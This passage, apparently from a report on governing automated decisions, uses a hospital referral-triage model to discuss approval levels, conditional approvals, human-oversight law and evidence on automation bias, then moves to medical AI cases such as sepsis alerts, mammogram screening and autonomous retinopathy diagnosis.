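| Governance level | What it may do | At the hospital | When it must pass the decision up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Approve changes that can't affect a decision about a patient | The booking office rewrites the help text on the nurse's screen | The change could alter a mark or what the nurse does with it |
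| Risk function | Challenge the ratings, and block a request until the evidence is complete | Two reviewers from outside the project rate the threats again | The evidence is complete, or the team disputes the block |
| Committee | Approve uses whose harm is moderate and reversible | The model only changes the order in which nurses read the day's letters | Somebody could suffer serious or permanent harm |
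| Executive or board | Accept a risk of serious harm, within a limit that the board has set | The model marks letters, and a nurse confirms each mark | The law requires outside permission |
| Regulator | Allow, restrict or forbid a product or use, where the law provides for this | The provider may need permission to sell the model for this purpose | |

The same model appears at different levels because the hospital can use it in different ways. If nurses read all the letters by the end of the day, a poor reading order delays a patient by a few hours, so a committee can approve this use. If the model's mark influences which queue a patient joins, a mistake can delay a diagnosis by months, so the medical director has to decide. The full board would have to decide whether to let the model turn patients away without a nurse reading their letters, and it would have good reason to refuse.

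The levels of approval are cumulative. The board shouldn't consider a request that the risk function hasn't reviewed, and a regulator's permission for the product doesn't show that this hospital has enough nurses to use it safely. Many hospitals already have a committee that could do part of this work, just as companies that operate driverless cars have people who approve each software release.

There should also be some uses that nobody may approve. In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggested listing unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright. The hospital could decide in advance never to use the model to rank family doctors, so that a committee would not have to consider the idea on its merits later.

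An approver also has to know what will happen if they refuse the system. Suppose the nurses do as well in their practice test as in the earlier example, which leaves about 42 urgent patients a year misfiled, two of them because of laboratory faults. If the consultants' sample shows that nurses working without the model already misfile about 60 urgent letters a year, refusing the model isn't the safe option. If they misfile only 20, the case for buying it is weak. The approval request should give the number misfiled both with and without the model.

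### Approval with conditions

A plain "approved" leaves too much open. A year later, nobody will remember whether it covered dentists' letters or depended on a nurse reading everything. The medical director's approval could look like this instead:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 of the model, for family doctors' letters about adults, with a nurse confirming every mark |
| Approver | The medical director, by name |
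| Owner | The head of outpatient services, by name |
| Residual risk | About 42 urgent patients a year in the wrong pile from ordinary errors and laboratory faults, against about 60 without the model |
| Before launch | The daily check passes its rehearsal, and the model catches at least 180 of 200 urgent letters |
| Expiry | Twelve months after launch |
| Early review | Any of the events on the attached list |
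| Suspension | The nurse in charge of the shift may switch the model off, and only the medical director may switch it back on |

The owner is a person rather than a department because an individual can be identified as absent or in breach of their duties, and somebody has to notice when the expiry date is near. If the owner leaves, the hospital names a successor before the owner's last day or suspends the model.

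The software should stop showing marks on the expiry date unless the medical director has signed again. If the approval continues until the next review, the date means very little, because a busy hospital can keep postponing the review. But an expiry date works only if the hospital could go back to reading letters by hand. If it has cut the nurses' posts, the medical director will sign regardless of the evidence.

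The hospital can use the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as a starting point for its list of events that trigger an early review. Under the guide, significant changes include an upgrade to what the system can do, a different population of clients, and use for a related or different service. Routine maintenance, security patches and moving the system unchanged to another server don't count. Retraining doesn't count either, unless it significantly affects how the system works.

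The exception for retraining is risky for the hospital, which can't know whether a retrained model works differently until somebody has tested it. It should therefore run its 200 urgent letters through every new version. If the model still catches at least 180, the approval stands. Otherwise, the old version stays in use while the medical director looks at the results. The hospital also needs triggers that have nothing to do with a planned change:

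- The monthly run of old letters gives noticeably different marks.
- Nurses start confirming marks faster than anyone could read the letters.
- The risk register's running total goes above the board's limit.
- A patient suffers serious harm after a wrong mark.

Some conditions will be impossible to meet in full. Perhaps 11 surgeries still send their letters on paper, and the software that counts blood results can't read the tables in the scanned letters. The medical director may waive the daily check for those surgeries, provided that nurses read their letters without seeing the mark. A waiver register records the requirement, the reason for the exception, the substitute measure, who signed the waiver and when it ends.

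Canadian departments can't grant themselves such exceptions. Under the Government of Canada's procedure, the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request before it goes to a review board for the whole government. A hospital has no equivalent board above it, but it could send every waiver to its own board of directors. If the medical director has renewed the same waiver three times, the hospital should either change the requirement or admit that the system doesn't meet it.

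Someone who works with the model must have the power to suspend it, because a committee that meets once a month can't reliably keep to the hospital's ten-day deadline for stopping a failed model. The nurse in charge can, and she doesn't need to prove first that the model is broken. If she is wrong, staff read letters by hand for a day. Switching the model back on is more dangerous, so it requires the medical director's approval and an explanation of what went wrong.

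When a Canadian department uses proprietary software, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires that the government keep the right to test it, and to let outsiders examine it, when an audit or investigation makes this necessary. The hospital's contract must give it the same right, as well as the right to go back to the previous version and to stop paying while the model is off. If the hospital has to keep paying, its finance department will press for the model to be turned back on.

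### How approval goes wrong

Approval often fails because too many people share it. A form might have six signatures. The security team has checked the encryption, the lawyers have checked the contract, the privacy officer has checked where the letters go, and finance, purchasing and IT have done their parts. All six signed honestly, but nobody has accepted the risk that a patient with cancer will wait for months in the wrong queue. More signatures can make this worse, because each person assumes that someone else has dealt with the risk. The form should have a separate line for the residual risk, to be signed by one named person.

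A committee can also lack the power to refuse. It may "review" or "note" a system after the hospital has signed the contract, when it can object but not stop the purchase. One way to check is to search two years of minutes for a project that the committee rejected, delayed or changed. If there isn't one, the committee probably has no veto or has never dared to use it, though the projects may all have been excellent. The hospital's rules should state that nobody may sign the contract or turn the model on without the committee's written consent, and that only a named executive may overrule it, in writing.

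Thresholds also give project teams an incentive to aim for a lower level. If Level III means six months of extra work, a team can try to stay at Level II by looking for one more mitigation point, leaving a difficult question as "unknown", or splitting the project. The hospital might buy a program that summarises letters, then one that scores urgency, then one that moves letters between queues according to the score. Each purchase looks modest, but together the programs decide who gets an appointment.

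Canada's rules close part of this gap. The Government of Canada counts a summary or score as part of the decision if an official uses it to decide. It also applies the directive to pilots that affect real people, so a department can't avoid an assessment by calling the system an experiment. But departments assess each system separately, so three Level II systems don't count as one Level III system.

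The hospital can avoid this by grading the decision instead of the product. Every tool that contributes to the decision belongs in the same threat model and needs the same approver, even if the hospital bought the tools separately. When somebody proposes adding a summary to the nurse's screen, the medical director has to review it together with the marks, the booking software and the number of letters each nurse reads in a day.

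## Deciding which decisions a person must keep

The medical director approved the referral model on condition that a nurse confirms every mark. This check takes more staff time than any of the hospital's other controls, and it achieves very little if the nurse spends four seconds on a three-page letter. The hospital should work out what it wants people to do before it decides where to put them.

### Two reasons for keeping a person

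People can catch errors and answer for decisions. Answering for a decision means explaining it to the person affected, listening to objections, changing the outcome if it was wrong and taking the consequences if the decision was careless.

Catching errors and answering for decisions need different arrangements. An error must be caught before it does harm, and software can do some of this work, as the hospital's daily count of blood results does. Only a person can answer for a decision, but that can wait until the patient objects. A nurse who never found a mistake could still explain to a patient why the hospital turned him away, and a reviewer could catch most of the model's errors without any patient knowing that she exists.

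An organisation that confuses the two may appoint somebody who can do neither. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who checks 80 letters a day and has a large "confirm" button to click could easily end up in this position. It is fair to hold her responsible for a letter only if she had time to read it and could change the mark. The medical director is responsible for the decision to use the model.

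### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These automated decisions may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

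Much depends on the word "solely". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse somebody a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score. If nurses nearly always confirm the referral model's mark, the mark might count as a decision for the same reason. But a court might treat a hospital's own nurse differently, because SCHUFA sold its score to another company.

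A Dutch case shows what a court may look for in a human reviewer. Uber closed four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged the closures. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

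Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted to move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions, according to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), but member states resisted. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a draft from April, keeps the ban and its exceptions but relaxes the test for contracts, so that a company could call automation necessary even if a person could have made the decision. This change would have strengthened Uber's position, according to a trade union institute's study reported by Turki. However, it would not make review meaningful if the reviewer has no authority.

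The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the amendments become law, the existing Article 22 applies.

The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them object and give them access to a person who can intervene. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Decisions that use health data are still restricted more tightly, so the reform helps British hospitals less than British lenders.

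The EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (Identifying people by biometrics has an extra rule that requires two people.)

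Neither article is in force yet for high-risk systems. The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

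Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, although people often read it that way. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 open-source projects in areas that the Act treats as high-risk. A model made or directly informed decisions in 45 of them, and only nine of those had a built-in step for human approval. The researchers assumed that the Act requires such a step, but a deployer could also comply by having someone watch the system and intervene. Many of the projects have probably never made a decision about a real person, so the count mainly shows how often developers include an approval step when nobody asks for one.

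Some US states have written narrower rules for health insurers. Since July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including software. California's SB 1120 reserves such denials for licensed health professionals. Texas's SB 815 goes further and forbids insurers' reviewers to make a denial "wholly or partly" with an automated system.

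None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch, and neither does Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. The hospital therefore has to decide how good a reviewer needs to be.

### When review pays

Review is worth its cost, as a way of catching errors, when

*p* · *d* · *c* > *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *h*

Here *p* is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *c* is the harm an uncaught error does. The cost of reviewing one output is *r*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns is *f*, and the harm of overturning one is *h*. The left side is the harm an average review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the average harm from the reviewer's own mistakes.

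The model marks 17,580 letters a year routine or no appointment, and 100 of them are truly urgent, so *p* is 0.57%. Suppose the hospital values the harm of a missed urgent patient, *c*, at £20,000, and each review costs £15. Suppose also that nurses wrongly upgrade 2% of the correct letters, each time wasting an urgent slot worth £500. The right side is then about £25 per letter. Since *p* · *c* is about £114, review pays only if *d* exceeds 25 / 114, or about 22%.

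Over a year, a good reviewer and a poor one compare as follows:

| | Catches 60% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients caught | 60 | 20 |
| Harm prevented | £1,200,000 | £400,000 |
| Cost of reading 17,580 letters | £263,700 | £263,700 |
| Cost of 350 wrong upgrades | £174,800 | £174,800 |
| Balance | £761,500 gained | £38,500 lost |

The 20% result depends heavily on *c*, which is a judgement about how much a delayed diagnosis matters. If the hospital valued the harm at £25,000 instead, a reviewer who caught 20% would be worth having. The hospital should therefore try several values of *c* before it cuts anyone's job.

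The hospital should also calculate whether review pays for each pile separately. Of the 2,420 letters that the model marks urgent, 1,520 are false alarms, each costing a £500 slot. A nurse who wrongly downgrades 2% of the 900 truly urgent letters delays 18 patients, at a cost of £20,000 each. Review therefore saves money only if she catches more than about 52% of the false alarms. The hospital might do better to accept urgent marks without review, though the medical director would have to approve this change first.

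The formula treats *d* as fixed, but *d* probably falls as errors get rarer and the reviewer stops expecting them. A better model also makes the test harder to pass. If the model missed 50 urgent patients instead of 100, the nurse would have to catch about 44% of them.

It also uses an average year. In a month when the laboratory fault goes unnoticed, the model misses 33 urgent patients instead of eight. The benefit of nurses who catch only 20% of errors then exceeds their cost by about £96,000 for the month, which more than covers their loss over the other eleven. They might catch far more than 20%, because they can still read the blood results that the model no longer recognises. The daily check does the same job for less money, but the nurses may also notice a fault that no check was designed to find.

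The formula also doesn't account for which patients the nurse catches. If she finds the obvious mistakes but misses the same vague letters as the model, her 60% may include few of the people who would have come to the most harm. Finally, the formula leaves out the value of having someone to answer to patients. A hospital could calculate that review isn't worth doing and still owe an explanation to every patient it turns away.

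### Do people catch the errors?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

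When a model improves, the people using it may make fewer mistakes than before, even if they fall further behind what the model could do alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to conclude from this meta-analysis that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The wider gap raises the question of whether to keep the reviewer, but the better model isn't doing harm.

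The more useful result for the hospital is that people and a model together tend to do better than either alone when the people are better at the task than the model. Suppose, as before, that nurses on their own misfile 60 urgent letters a year and the model misfiles 100. If nurses catch 60% of the letters the model misfiles, the two together misfile 40, fewer than either would alone.

More recent experiments have planted errors in AI advice and counted how many of them people accept. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other half could consult advice that contained deliberate mistakes on three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged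 about 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the result is worrying because the doctors had the training that organisations usually propose as the remedy.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for interview with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. People chose candidates of different races at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time. If an employer had relied on these reviewers to remove the model's bias, most of it would have remained in decisions approved by a person.

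*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, who solved reasoning puzzles and could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers had secretly set the assistant's answers to be right or wrong. In one experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it overruled a wrong answer only about one time in five. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect. This catch rate of about 20% is just below what the hospital needs, although puzzles for paid volunteers differ greatly from referral letters.

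The design of the task also affects how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions for labelling images. Some had to correct every mistake they reported, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Changing a mark on the nurse's screen should therefore take no more clicks than confirming it. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI found more errors.

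People did catch errors in at least one real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the volunteers with the puzzles had only their own reasoning.

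These studies suggest that people catch more errors when they have information the model lacks and when disagreeing is easy. Asking them to be careful or sending them on a course is not enough. The studies don't provide a catch rate that the hospital can put into its formula.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that require this oversight. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He also thinks these policies do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. He thinks the public should then be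 able to review and reject the proposal.

Wilson and colleagues extend this complaint to the phrase "human in the loop". They say organisations use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does, which they call "humanwashing". The GDPR can encourage this because its right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions. Adding a nominal reviewer may therefore take that right away from the people affected.

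The evidence is arguably more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. The Allegheny staff did catch errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI. These results weaken any claim that oversight never works, but they don't answer Green's main point, because an agency still has to show that its own reviewers resemble the successful ones.

Others reply that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A benefits claimant may be entitled to a hearing from somebody with the power to change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to provide such a person, but it doesn't justify counting them as a safety control in the agency's risk register.

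Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical response in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They agree that appointing somebody isn't enough, and set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge.** The person can find out what matters about the system and the case. The nurse needs the whole letter and some idea of where the model tends to fail.
- **Power to intervene.** She can change the mark, and the booking software obeys her.
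- **Self-control.** She can act on her own judgement at four in the afternoon, after 70 letters.
- **Fitting intentions.** She is trying to find urgent patients, not to clear the list or please her manager.

The Dutch court asked about the knowledge and power of Uber's reviewers, both of which a court can check from documents. It is harder to prove that a reviewer was too tired or wanted to finish early, and the laws described above mostly leave these problems to the organisation. The conditions come from a philosophical and legal analysis, not an experiment, so meeting them doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate. They are most useful for working out what to change when a catch rate is low.

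They don't refute Green's objection, which is right about the burden of proof. The hospital's register already applies the same principle, since it gives untested nurses no credit.

### A reviewer measured by agreement

A dispute over the American insurer UnitedHealth Group shows how managers can undermine a reviewer's intentions. UnitedHealth runs private plans for older people under the public Medicare programme. Its subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital.

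In November 2023, the news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A case manager who thinks the patient needs another week must either ignore her judgement or miss the target. Even if she has the patient's file and the formal power to disagree, which would meet two of the four conditions, she would still catch almost none of the software's errors.

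Patients' families sued the same month. Their complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors, knowing that 90% of its denials were wrong. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, of every 100,000 denials, about 200 were appealed and 180 of those were reversed. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% doesn't measure the model's error rate, but the reversals do suggest that the reviewers let some bad denials through.

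UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found from UnitedHealthcare's own records that the company had refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The refusal rate doubled while the company was automating more of the process, but this alone doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise.

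The hospital can learn from the case before it is decided. It should never set a target for how often nurses agree with the model, or a speed target that they can meet only by agreeing. It can find out whether nurses catch the model's errors only by testing them on examples with known answers.

### Other ways to use a person

Nurses don't have to read every letter. With deferral, they read only the ones most likely to have a wrong mark, and the rule for a single letter comes from the same formula. If *q* is the chance that this particular mark is wrong, a nurse should read the letter when

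*q* > (*r* + *f* · *h*) / (*d* · *c* + *f* · *h*)

The threshold is about 0.2% (one letter in 480) if nurses catch 60%, and about 0.6% (one in 160) if they catch 20%.

Suppose the hospital sends nurses only the fifth of the non-urgent letters that the model is least certain about, and these 3,516 letters a year contain 70 of the 100 misses. If nurses catch 60% of those misses, they would find 42 urgent patients, and the balance would be about £753,000, almost the same as for reading everything. If they catch only 20%, the hospital would gain about £193,000 instead of making a loss. Nurses would also have five times as long for each letter, so they might catch more.

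With deferral, 18 more urgent patients stay in the wrong pile than if good nurses had read every letter. Deferral also relies on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. After the laboratory fault, the model might file a letter as routine with high confidence because it detected nothing alarming. The hospital should therefore add fixed rules, so that nurses always read letters about patients who used an interpreter, letters with missing pages and any letter that the model marks "no appointment". No person reads the remaining letters, so those decisions are solely automated and Article 22 applies to them.

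A human on the loop needs time to notice a problem and a way to undo it. Drivers who must take over from an automated car may have only seconds, but a routine appointment is weeks away, so a nurse can check the list the next morning with almost no loss. Wilson and colleagues distinguish receiving information from having control. If the nurse can see the bookings but has to ask the booking office to change one, she has information but not control. The hospital could also hold every "no appointment" reply for a day before sending it.

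Sampling audits measure the error rate but protect few patients. If consultants re-read 500 random non-urgent letters a month, they will find about three misses. Over a year, that gives a reasonable estimate of *p* and shows whether it is rising. However, most of the other patients whose letters were misfiled are still waiting. Audits work best alongside another arrangement, because they supply the figures for the formula.

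Appeals cost little and give people someone who will answer them, but they help only those who know about the decision and have the strength to contest it. A rejected loan applicant usually knows at once, but a patient given an appointment in eight weeks doesn't know that it should have been next Tuesday. The hospital needs an appeal route, with a named nurse whom patients and family doctors can ring, but it shouldn't expect appeals to reveal many of the model's errors.

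### Questions to ask, in order

The hospital should answer these questions for each kind of output, because the answers for "urgent" and "no appointment" may differ.

1. If this output is wrong, can somebody undo the harm? If not, a person must decide before it takes effect, or the hospital shouldn't use the model for it.
2. Does the law require a person, and at what point in the process? This sets the minimum, whatever the formula gives.
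3. Who will explain the decision to the person affected, and can that person change it?
4. What can the reviewer see that the model can't? If the answer is nothing, the reviewer will probably miss the same cases.
5. Does review pay at the catch rate that a test has shown? Without a test, use zero.
6. Would deferral, a delay before the decision takes effect, or a better automatic check protect more people for the same money?
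7. What would make the reviewer stop disagreeing? Look at workload, screen design, targets and what happened to the last person who overrode the system.
8. How often will somebody test the reviewer again, and what happens if the catch rate has dropped?

The first question is almost enough to settle who should decide "no appointment", because a patient who is never seen may not find out about a mistake in time. A nurse should read the letter and record her own decision before the screen shows her the mark. The hospital has more choice about "routine", and its answer depends on how often the nurses catch errors.

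### Testing the reviewer with seeded errors

A seeded-error test measures how many cases with known wrong outputs a reviewer catches when they are mixed into her ordinary work. Airports have long tested screeners this way. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test.

The hospital's practice list with 50 wrong marks is a quick version, but it will probably overstate the catch rate. People find more errors when errors are common, and in the nurses' real work only about one non-urgent mark in 176 is wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

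A better test spreads the 50 errors over six months of normal work, one every two or three days. This roughly doubles the number of wrong marks that the nurses see, which is still rare enough to be realistic. The head of audit could run it as follows:

1. Choose 50 old letters that consultants agree were urgent and whose patients have already had treatment. Change the names, and include each kind of failure in the register, such as a new template, a missing page or an unfamiliar blood result.
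2. Give each letter a routine mark and put it in the nurse's list. The booking software must recognise it as a test and book nothing, but the nurse's screen must show no difference.
3. Tell the nurses that tests happen, but not when. Their managers should not see individual results, or nurses will protect themselves by marking everything urgent.
4. Reveal each test as soon as the nurse has made her decision, so that she learns from it.
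5. Have consultants re-read a sample of the letters that nurses upgraded, to estimate *f*. A nurse who upgrades every letter catches every seeded error.

With these costs, the nurses need to catch more than 22% of errors for the review to be worth its cost. If they catch at least 18 of the 50, their true rate is very probably above that. If they catch ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, so the hospital would need a longer test.

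The pattern of misses shows what to fix. If nurses catch most errors in the morning and few after three o'clock, they need shorter lists. If they miss every letter that lacks a page, the screen should show how many pages the surgery sent. After each change, the head of audit repeats the test with new letters, and the new catch rate goes in the register with its range.

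## Medicine: alerts, screening and prescriptions

The referral nurse has to confirm every mark. Clinicians have quite different roles with the software that hospitals and health services already use, and in some cases they have no role until the decision has taken effect.

| Decision | What the software does | What the clinician does | Who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might this inpatient have sepsis? | Sends an alert | Decides whether to act on it | Each hospital |
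| Does this mammogram show cancer? | Scores the risk | Reads every image, alone or with a colleague | Device regulators, then the screening programme |
| Does this patient have diabetic eye disease? | Gives the result | Treats the patients whom the software refers | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then the clinic |
| Should this patient get another 90 days of tablets? | Approves the renewal or passes it to a doctor | Checks each renewal first, then afterwards, then only a sample | The state of Utah |

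### An alert that a doctor can ignore

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals choose the score at which staff get an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. At the tested threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, so it missed 1,709 cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Most of the flagged patients with sepsis had received antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 whose treatment was late, so a hospital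 using that threshold would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such case.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about the alert threshold, but changing the threshold can't fix a model that ranks patients poorly. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

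One reason may be that the original model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using Michigan records from 2018 to 2020. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, but 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance.

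Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore shouldn't be quoted as the current version's performance. But if each hospital has a slightly different model, a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another, so each hospital needs its own test.

Some sepsis alerts seem to help. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom a different system had flagged at five hospitals. Death rates were about 3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between patients or wards.

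No regulator reviewed Epic's original model before hospitals switched it on. The model came with record software the hospitals already had, so some may not have thought of it as a purchase. Whichever committee or manager ran a hospital's software approved it. The main threats were that the model would miss patients and that it would give so many false alerts that staff would stop reading them. A hospital could have estimated both from its own records before showing anyone an alert.

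### One radiologist or two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed both. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with the software, Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images.

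This is a form of deferral, except that a person also reads the low-risk cases. If the software gives a cancer a score of 3, one radiologist can still find it, though the low score may make her less suspicious.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the results for detection and workload, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added those for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They include tumours that the screening missed.

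| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The software cut the number of readings by 44% without noticeably increasing false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the study didn't show that the software reduces interval cancers. It did show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, which was its aim.

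Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and doctors often can't tell which of these will spread. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die when radiologists use the software.

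Even so, this is the best evidence for any system in this section, because it compares two complete ways of working. A programme elsewhere can't assume the same result, because MASAI used one product, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to save.

Approval has two parts. The manufacturer needs a CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements, and the screening programme then decides how to use the scores. The programme's decision matters more here, because the same software could also be used to leave low-scoring mammograms unread by any radiologist. A programme that adopts the MASAI method should track the daily share of mammograms that score 10, since a new X-ray machine could shift the scores. It should also know how many radiologists a return to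 double reading would require, and whether it still employs that many.

### A diagnosis without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. Many patients don't get the regular eye examinations they need. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, software that gives a result without an eye specialist looking at the images. Clinic staff photograph both retinas, and the software reports that the patient needs a specialist, that the patient should come back in a year, or that the images aren't good enough.

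Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software at ten primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They compared its results for 819 patients with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The software could give a result for 96% of patients.

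About one patient in eight with the disease would therefore get a false all-clear. This is easier to accept than a missed sepsis case because the disease usually develops slowly and another examination is due in a year. A positive result only sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct a mistake. Without the software, many patients may not be examined at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an examination with the software at the clinic or to an ordinary referral. Everyone in the software group was examined, compared with 22% of those referred.

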